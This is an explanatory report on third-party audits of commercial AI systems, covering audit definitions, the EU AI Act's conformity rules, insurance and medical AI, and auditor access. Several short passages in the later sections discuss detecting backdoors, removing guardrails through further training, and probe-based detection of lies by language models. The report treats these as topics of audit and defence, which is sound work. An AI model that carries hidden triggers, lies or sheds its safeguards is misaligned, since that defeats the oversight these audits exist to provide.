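# Third-party auditing of commercial AI systems: how audits work and where enforcement falls short

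## What a third-party AI audit is

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, against stated criteria and reports its findings. Companies use AI to rank job applicants, set insurance prices, decide who gets credit and choose what people see online. Most people affected by these systems cannot inspect them, and the companies that can also have an interest in selling them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside review could reduce this conflict of interest and bring in wider expertise. It also warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are intended to measure.

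Some laws impose an explanation duty, a requirement to tell people how or why an automated system reached a decision about them. Each explanation goes to one person and covers one decision, while an audit reports on how a system or company performs in general.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers evidence and compares it with a set of requirements, called the audit criteria, to produce a finding.

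Financial auditors use a similar scheme. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explicitly requires at least one intended reader other than the party responsible for the matter being examined. The other four elements are a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

Suppose a developer sells a tool that scores job applications. The subject of the audit is the version employers use. A criterion might be a limit on how far the tool's pass rate for women may fall below the rate for men, and the evidence would be the scores of several thousand real applicants. The finding is whether the tool stayed within that limit. Based on that finding, an employer can stop using the tool, and a regulator can open a case.

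Drawing on their own audits of hiring tools at the firm BABL AI, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that audit criteria must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can actually obtain. They also want a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, because readers need one to act. They therefore distinguish audits from impact assessments, which tend to end in an open list of risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies a related test to legislation. It counts evaluation and verification rules, but excludes requirements for periodic audits if they don't specify what the auditor must examine.

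### First, second and third party

In a first-party review, the company checks itself. Banks do this when they test their own models, as the US Federal Reserve told them to in its supervisory letter SR 11-7. Lam and colleagues classify this testing as self-assessment.

In a second-party review, a customer checks a supplier. US forensic laboratories, for example, buy software that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person, and each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. The tests should establish the range of samples on which the software performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five laboratories' test reports with ASB 018, a 2020 standard for such tests. All five could pass as compliant, yet none used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use. This was possible because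 the standard asks laboratories to "address" and "consider" matters and leaves key concepts undefined. In *United States v. Ortiz*, a court excluded the software's output because the sample fell outside the limits the laboratory had set, a basis for exclusion that courts lack when a laboratory sets no limits.

A third-party audit is done by someone outside that relationship. For example, the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicted adolescent pregnancies in Salta, Argentina. The laboratory reconstructed the system from its published methodology and found contaminated training data and a biased database, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026).

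Definitions of a third-party auditor differ. ISO includes certification bodies and regulators, and reserves "second party" for customers and others with an interest in the organisation. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, count an auditor as third party only if it has no contract with the company, and otherwise as second party. A certifying firm hired by a developer would therefore be a third party under ISO's definition and a second party under theirs. Their rule addresses the risk that a client can pressure an auditor it has hired. But it would exclude the ordinary financial audit, which the audited company pays for, and Groves and colleagues concede that the distinction is often unclear in practice. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The wider definition, which includes any independent outside body regardless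 of who pays it, fits commercial AI better. Payment can then be considered separately, when judging how far to trust the finding.

### Evaluations, certifications and inspections

A model evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit can include both, and it ends in assurance that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, evaluate models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that developers then fixed. The testing becomes an audit only when someone compares the results with a stated requirement or claim and reports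 the conclusion. Some developers bring in outside testers only for specialist skills or extra staff during busy periods of testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body.

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a company, product or person meets a standard. It is usually based on an audit, but customers see the certificate. One example is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it a low bar because it covers a company's governance processes and documents, not how any deployed system behaves. A certified company could therefore still sell a biased hiring tool.

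An inspection is an examination by a public authority under its own legal powers, as when the US Food and Drug Administration inspects a drug maker. ISO and Lam and colleagues both treat inspections as a kind of external audit. Inspectors and private auditors can use similar methods, but an inspector can often compel access and penalise a company directly, while a private auditor depends on someone else for both.

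### What the auditor examines, and how closely

An audit can examine the developer, which builds an AI system and sells or licenses it ("provider" in EU law, often "vendor" in hiring law), or the deployer, which uses the system on people, as an employer or a lender does. One company can be both. When they are separate, an auditor invited by the deployer may find that the developer holds the important material. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes this problem in an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

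Auditors also differ in how much access they have to a system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the values it computes while running). *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats black-box access as the minimum and gives an example where it isn't enough. Having the weights lets an auditor test whether a little further training would remove a chatbot's guardrails. Diakopoulos's general rule is that access should match the question, so a check for unequal outcomes may need much less.

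The question an auditor asks depends on whether the audit covers a model, a whole product or a company's procedures. For software that flags possible skin cancers, an audit of the model would measure, among other things, the share of real cancers it catches. An audit of the product would also cover the camera, the screen and what doctors do with a warning. An audit of procedures would examine who at the company can stop a release and what happens after a complaint. People mix up these kinds of audit. Davis and colleagues point to one study that set out to audit melanoma-detection systems but measured only the models inside them.

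Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading AI developers to cover the whole organisation. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. There is still a case for starting with the model, because good procedures don't prove that the current model behaves well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates model-level audits as the strongest direct signal of dangerous capabilities, though also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date.

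### How loosely people use the word

Davis and colleagues examined whether AI auditing had adopted the system integration audit, which checks that parts that work separately also work together. Aerospace has had such audits since the 1960s. The team gathered 4,259 documents, nearly all of them through searches of six academic databases in November 2024. They kept 58 that dealt with audits of AI and covered the connections around the model, not just the model itself. They chose not to impose a definition of "audit", so the 58 are a fair sample of what authors in this area call an audit.

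Davis and colleagues write that an audit in aerospace requires an independent outside auditor, a recognised standard or certification scheme, and tests at the same level as the fault, so that a whole-system fault gets a whole-system test. The rule for choosing the documents they reviewed nearly guaranteed that the third requirement would be met, but most documents did not meet the other two. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the term "auditor", and in about 40% the system's end users took a leading part in the auditing. Only 19% produced an audit summary or report, and about a third produced a pass-or-fail result or something like it. Between them, the audits were meant to assess 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble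 evaluations than formal audits".

Some of this is to be expected in a young research field. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one, so they have no client to report to. The team also acknowledges that academic databases may under-represent industry's work. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what paid auditors do, but better evidence of how the word "audit" is used. A buyer who reads "audited" in a sales brochure cannot infer that an outsider did the work, that there was a standard, or that a report exists.

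### From face-recognition tests to a legal duty

Outside testing of commercial AI became widely known through software that analyses faces. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019 and found that the companies named in the first study had reduced their errors. No law had required them to, so the improvement seems to have been largely due to publicity. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list three Indian studies that adapted the method to Indian faces and voices. All three found that the same services performed much worse than on Western benchmarks.

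Those researchers had black-box access and no contract with the companies. Under Groves and colleagues' contract rule, their work is the purest form of third-party audit. Lam and colleagues would not call it an audit in the conventional sense, because the researchers had no formal access to the systems. New York City later made formal audits a legal duty through Local Law 144, in force from July 2023, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools.

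### From trigger to enforcement

A law, a contract or a scandal can trigger an audit. The auditor gets access to the system, runs tests and issues a report, and then someone enforces the findings or does not. An audit has consequences only if every step works. Each step depends on the one before it, so excellent testing cannot make up for a report that nobody sees. Some of the clearest examples of these steps failing come from systems that governments use.

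Often nothing triggers an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published external audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They blame the lack of anyone with both the leverage and the obligation to demand and fund such work. Their publisher, Eticas, carries out audits and would gain from more demand, but that interest doesn't easily explain the low count. Even when someone attempts an audit, they may not get access. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records across government databases, but was refused access and published its method and human rights findings instead.

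Faults in testing are harder to spot because the report can look complete. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own audit of AI safety benchmarks and identified five kinds of technical failure that could produce a conclusion without being visible in the published numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their results, none qualified as confirmed. The study covers only two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

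Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a system that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk of harm, and found that in practice the system detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it has never been published in full. When Galdon Clavell and Magaard described the findings six years later, they could not name the country.

Accountability may fail most often at enforcement. Interviews in *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of gaps in accountability for AI, point to enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck once someone has diagnosed a problem. Diakopoulos notes that audits produce information, which somebody else has to understand and use. A weak audit can do harm at this stage by making a poor system look credible. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted a DNA program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of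 admitting its results, but the standard ASB 018 shows how little compliance can require.

Two civil-society organisations brought a constitutional challenge to the city of Buenos Aires's use of face recognition to find fugitives, and the court ordered technical examinations of the system. In 2022 the examinations showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, although the law allowed them to look only for people on it. The court then declared the system unconstitutional.

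## Which commercial systems are audited

Lawsuits like the one in Buenos Aires lead to some audits of commercial systems, but more often a law requires the audit, a customer asks for it or the company chooses to have one. The reason for an audit tends to determine who picks the auditor and how much of the result the public sees.

Few US laws require an outside audit. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, notes that legislators across the country have introduced many AI bills, but that few have become law and those are limited in reach. The table below lists the main kinds of audit and some official reviews that resemble them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale.

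| Kind of system | Trigger | Who audits | What they check | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools in New York City | Law (Local Law 144) | Independent auditor | Differences in results by sex and race | Summary on the employer's website |
| Very large online platforms in the EU, such as TikTok and Facebook | Law (Digital Services Act) | Audit firm hired by the platform | Compliance with the platform's legal duties | Yes, with redactions |
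| Meta's delivery of housing adverts in the US | Court settlement (2022) | Guidehouse, a consultancy | Whether the people who see an advert resemble those eligible to see it | Partly |
| Frontier models | Mostly the developer's choice | Government institutes and specialist testers | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Sometimes, often in summary |
| Insurers' models in Colorado | Law | No outside auditor; the insurer reports to the state regulator | Governance and unfair discrimination | No |
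| Insurers' AI in 12 pilot states | Regulators' power to examine insurers | State regulators | Controls, accuracy, discrimination, transparency and privacy | No |
| Medical AI in the US | Law | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | Summary |
| Medical AI in the EU | Law | Notified body, for most diagnostic software | Safety and performance, plus AI Act requirements from August 2028 | Seldom in full |
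| Biometric systems in the EU | Law, from December 2027 | Notified body, or the developer itself if it follows official standards | AI Act requirements | Not the full assessment |
| A company's AI management system | Customer demand or the company's choice | Certification body | Procedures and documents | Certificate only |

Other places that regulate hiring software have not followed New York City in requiring audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two state laws that rely on notice instead. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in covered decisions, and they may not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must give applicants and employees the tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of personal data it analyses. Connecticut does not require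 a bias audit, which tests whether results differ between groups, but employers have some reason to pay for one because the state's courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

A few hiring companies have invited outside audits that the law did not require. Researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics's candidate-screening software with the company's cooperation and published their findings in 2021. Outside testing of frontier models also still depends largely on the developer's consent, though Illinois legislators have addressed the subject in SB 315 and the White House has done so in an accord.

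Customer demand mostly produces certificates. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services have announced certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. The German testing company TÜV SÜD offers a voluntary certificate for AI products, based on an early check against the EU's AI rules. According to PresseBox, a press-release service, this certificate does not replace the declaration that EU law requires from the manufacturer, nor does it allow use of the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. A buyer could therefore see TÜV SÜD's name on a product that has not yet completed the legal process.

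### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act, a law that entered into force in August 2024, relies on conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets EU legal requirements. Either the developer or a notified body carries it out, depending on the system. To find out which, a developer works through four steps:

1. It checks whether the Act bans the system. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered, among other things, AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
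2. It checks whether the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. Medical devices and lifts are examples. If so, the AI is high-risk.
3. It checks Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 1 is biometrics. Points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A developer may still conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system.
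4. If none of this applies, the system needs no conformity assessment, though it may have lighter duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules in July 2026. It narrowed the second step by specifying that AI does not perform a safety function if it only assists users, saves time or improves performance. Such AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The regulation also moved industrial machinery to a separate regime, under which the European Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

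The third step leaves much to the developer's judgement. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on the high-risk thresholds and how human oversight affects them. Until the guidelines are final, two developers with similar products could reach different conclusions in good faith.

Most systems covered by Annex III never go to an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43*, the part of the Act that assigns the type of assessment, puts everything in points 2 to 8 through "internal control", meaning that the developer assesses its own system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among these uses, so the systems that decide who gets a job interview or a loan are self-assessed.

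Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The developer of a CV-ranking tool, for example, would first verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It would then check its technical documentation against the rules on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it would confirm that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It could then sign the declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. Authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the tool before an employer starts using it.

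Biometrics is the exception within Annex III. The category covers remote identification (such as face recognition in a crowd), sorting people by physical traits, and emotion recognition. The developer of such a system may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written to support EU law) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body to examine both its quality management system and its technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

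The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore leave hiring and credit systems self-assessed even if self-assessment proved ineffective.

Manufacturers follow their own sector's rules for assessing products, with the AI requirements added. If those rules let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, it can still do so, but only if it also applies standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A product does not need assessment by a notified body just because it is high-risk under the Act.

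### Dates, standards and the shortage of assessors

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The AI Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and said that keeping the old date risked significantly increasing costs.

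The standards are late. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC first had until April 2025 to deliver them, and later until August 2026. After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only a reference in the EU's Official Journal then creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume a developer who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement.

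CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the EU AI Act. The standard sets out how a developer should run its quality management system. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But EN 18286 covers the company's processes, while the rules on data, accuracy and robustness concern the system itself. If the biometric rules applied today, EN 18286 alone would not be enough to let a face-recognition company assess itself.

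The missing standards will arrive close to the deadline. The *Fiche technique AI Act standards* from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, still lists the risk management standard as a draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists forecast publication dates of January 2027 for *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and 30 May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1*, on logging. If the Commission again takes about three months to put a standard in final legal form, developers would have the logging standard around the end of August, three months before they must comply.

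Notified bodies, the only organizations allowed to carry out the outside assessments, are even scarcer. Very few appear to have been designated under the AI Act, and there may be none. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation officially recognizes a body's competence, but notification is a further step. The state officially tells the Commission and other member states that it has verified and designated the body, according to *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

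Medical-device assessors, known as notified bodies, have complained about the delay. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB, which represents them, expected that designation might not begin until early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate the assessors and have them assess the devices. Team-NB has an interest in an easier process, and it wrote before the final text was out. The final text eased the problem by letting bodies already designated under laws such as the medical-device rules assess the AI requirements too, if their earlier designation tested certain competences. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself.

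Even after the new dates, the Act will exempt most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. One sale is enough to qualify, so a developer that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same version to new customers without any assessment. Developers update software often, so many exemptions may not last long, but the developer will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

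### Insurers' models

US insurance regulators already have the power to examine insurers and are now using it to look at AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has written a set of questions called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Its pilot began in March 2026. According to an NAIC summary (2026), states are using the tool in financial and market conduct examinations of insurers and in general inquiries. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide, lists twelve participating states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania.

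Regulators can start with general questions and then use further sections of the tool to examine a company's use of AI in more depth, according to NAIC slides. Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* reports that the main concern is harm to consumers through inaccuracy, discrimination, lack of transparency and loss of privacy. The tool also covers the risk that AI could weaken an insurer's finances. Insurers use AI to decide whom to cover, set prices, evaluate claims and detect fraud. The NAIC has since widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

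The pilot is closer to a structured inquiry than a full audit. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, said its purpose was to better understand what companies are doing and what controls they have. No state has to use the tool, but Foley warns that states that do may require their insurers to participate. Regulators also plan to use their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, so policyholders won't learn how their own insurer did.

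Colorado has gone further than most states. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The law's regulations began with life insurers in 2023 and expanded to car and health insurers in 2025. Companies must govern and document their use of such models and report to the Division of Insurance, but they don't have to hire an outside auditor. Regulators elsewhere are still gathering basic facts. In November 2026, California, one of the pilot states, was asking insurers how they use AI and planning a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

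### Medical AI

Medicine has the most developed system of checks before sale. In the United States, the FDA reviews many AI products as medical devices and publishes a summary of the evidence for those it allows onto the market. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist having to read them. The company had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who didn't.

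Few other commercial AI products have such a clear public record of what the developer claimed, how it tested the claim and what an outside body concluded. But many devices get a lighter review, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Some software is not subject to device review, including certain tools that advise doctors and let them check the basis for the advice.

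In the EU, a notified body assesses most diagnostic software under medical-device law, whether or not the software uses AI. Roy reports in *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* that the Commission set new procedures for these assessments in May 2026 to give manufacturers more certainty. From August 2028, the same assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements.

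### Widely used systems with no general audit duty

Tenant screening companies sell landlords reports and scores that predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the companies that compile these reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and lets renters dispute errors, but it does not require an outside audit. Annex III of the EU AI Act has no entry for private renting, although a product that scores a renter's creditworthiness could fall under its entry for credit. A lawsuit can still lead an individual company to accept outside review. In a 2024 settlement, the US firm SafeRent agreed to get outside validation before using a new score on applicants with housing vouchers.

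No US federal law requires lenders in general to hire an independent auditor to test their credit models for bias, though bank supervisors can examine the models that banks use, and discrimination law applies to every lender. Some mortgage scores do need outside approval, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy home loans, may use only credit scores that have passed a validation process. Their regulator approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in 2022. In the EU, credit scoring will be classed as high-risk from December 2027, but developers will assess their own systems.

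Most business chatbots, such as one on a shop's website, need no outside assessment under US federal law or the AI Act. The EU requires that customers be told they are talking to a machine. The AI Act classifies systems by their use, so the same model would become part of a high-risk system if a company built it into a product for ranking job applicants. Mistakes by ordinary chatbots come to light mainly through complaints. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

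### The case against wider mandates

Companies object to the cost of audits, and insurers have resisted even the NAIC's questions. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported in December that the NAIC's evaluation tool would need more drafts. Cost is a serious objection for small developers, who can't spread it over many customers. The objection is weaker for EU high-risk systems, because self-assessment already requires the quality system and technical documentation that a notified body would review, so an outside assessment would mainly add fees and waiting time. The EU has also let smaller companies meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way.

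A better argument is that testing methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which supports outside assessment in principle, points out that assessors struggle to predict how people will use an AI system and that few agree on the key risks. A compulsory pass-or-fail test for every general-purpose chatbot would probably measure the wrong things.

That objection is weaker where a system sorts people and someone records the results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, all involving one leading hiring platform. The researchers found that the platform's recommendations disproportionately disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. They estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced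 if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. A gap like this doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but existing methods were enough to measure it. Auditors could make the same comparison for tenant screening or credit if they could get or estimate the applicants' race.

Companies also fear that auditors will expose trade secrets. Confidential examinations, like those in the insurance pilot, protect these secrets but leave the public uninformed. New York City's hiring law is a compromise that requires employers to publish a summary of the audit's results but not the model or its code. The summary shows rejected applicants how a tool treats different groups without revealing much that would help a competitor copy it.

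## What auditors are allowed to see

Companies that worry about trade secrets can restrict what an auditor sees, even before anyone decides what to publish. The usual terms for access, "black-box" and "white-box", don't indicate whether the auditor saw training data or company records. An audit report is hard to interpret if it doesn't say what the auditor could see, because a finding of no problems could be based on a week of using a chatbot or on months of work inside the company.

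### From the public product to the company's files

Anyone can test a product that is open to the public. An auditor can open a chatbot account and see what customers see, including faults that controlled tests may miss, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits can keep the sample too small for firm conclusions. These tests also come too late to stop a bad release. Auditors may be unable to test hiring software this way, since often only employers can log in.

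A programming interface, or API, lets the auditor's software send thousands of inputs and record the answers. An auditor of a hiring tool could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the results. Such tests yield concrete evidence about the system itself, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Before a release, a developer can also give the auditor access to a version of the model without safety training, or switch off the filters. The auditor can then tell a model that can't answer a dangerous question from one that merely refuses. Because auditors can't try most possible inputs, black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out others. They are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

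Most systems compute a score before they give an answer. A hiring tool may give a "yes" to two applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.90, and only the scores show that one nearly failed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an auditor who sees the probabilities can estimate how likely a harmful reply is without waiting for the model to produce one. However, the scores don't show what they are based on.

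An auditor who has a model's weights and activations can test its guardrails with further training and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with only black-box access can only collect conversations and look for signs of tailoring. If nobody could work out the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to them. Methods for reading activations are still imperfect, and they don't show how the company uses the model.

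Access to training data helps auditors trace a model's faults to their source. A hiring tool, for example, may favour men because the past decisions it learned from did. Auditors can also check whether the developer used copyrighted work, or whether test questions leaked into the training data and inflated the model's scores. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Developers can also give partial access, which Charnock and colleagues describe as ranging from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the data itself. Auditors still have to test the model, because flawed data doesn't prove that the model behaves badly.

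Company documents and staff can show whether a company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor might need board minutes, incident reports, records of computing use and interviews, among other things. An auditor could learn from these, for example, that managers released a model over the safety team's objections. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents alone are weaker evidence, because they describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work.

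A deployer that uses someone else's model typically has the logs and the instructions it gave the model, but not the weights or training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The deployer's auditor could establish how a hiring tool treated last year's applicants, but perhaps not why it treated them that way.

Time also limits what auditors can do with their access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only the obvious faults. Investigations after an incident can be just as short. METR, a research non-profit, had six days at OpenAI's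 offices to examine the Hugging Face break-in and could not query the main model involved.

### How many cases an auditor needs

For a bias audit, a shortage of cases can matter more than a lack of access to the model. Suppose that in a sample of applicants a hiring tool moves forward 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The 5-point gap is only an estimate. If the sample has the same number of men and women, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

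margin = 1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates (the share of each group that the tool moves forward), n is the number of applicants in each group, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. With 100 men and 100 women, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.4975 / 100), or about 14 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in women's favour to 19 points in men's.

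To find the sample needed for a chosen margin, the auditor rearranges the formula:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

A margin of error of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 765 applicants per group. Even then, the range for the gap runs from roughly zero to 10 points, so the auditor could only just conclude that a gap exists. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 3,060 applicants per group, because halving the margin quadruples the required sample.

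The formula assumes random samples of independent cases. A small employer may not get 765 applications from women in a year, and many records don't include race or sex. Access to the model's weights would not provide more applicant data. An auditor with API access can test as many invented CVs as it likes, but the results then depend on how closely the invented applicants resemble real ones.

### What access, data and computing power each add

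Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access, data and compute (computing power) can substitute for one another. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the model's scores, then its hidden layers (the successive stages of its computation) one at a time, working back from the output. They varied data by changing the number of queries, and compute by changing the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

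| Task | Models audited | What the probe had to do | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and compute |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Detect when the developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
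| Lies | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Detect when a reply is a lie | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

The first two tasks used classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained them to have a wide range of gaps between the groups. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, probably because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

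In the manipulation task, the simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's answer with its answer to a similar input from the opposite class. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of manipulated from honest answers. Probes given only the final answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how much data or compute they had. On average, access to the model's score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The total was roughly 0.69, so many manipulated answers were hard to spot even with deep access. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

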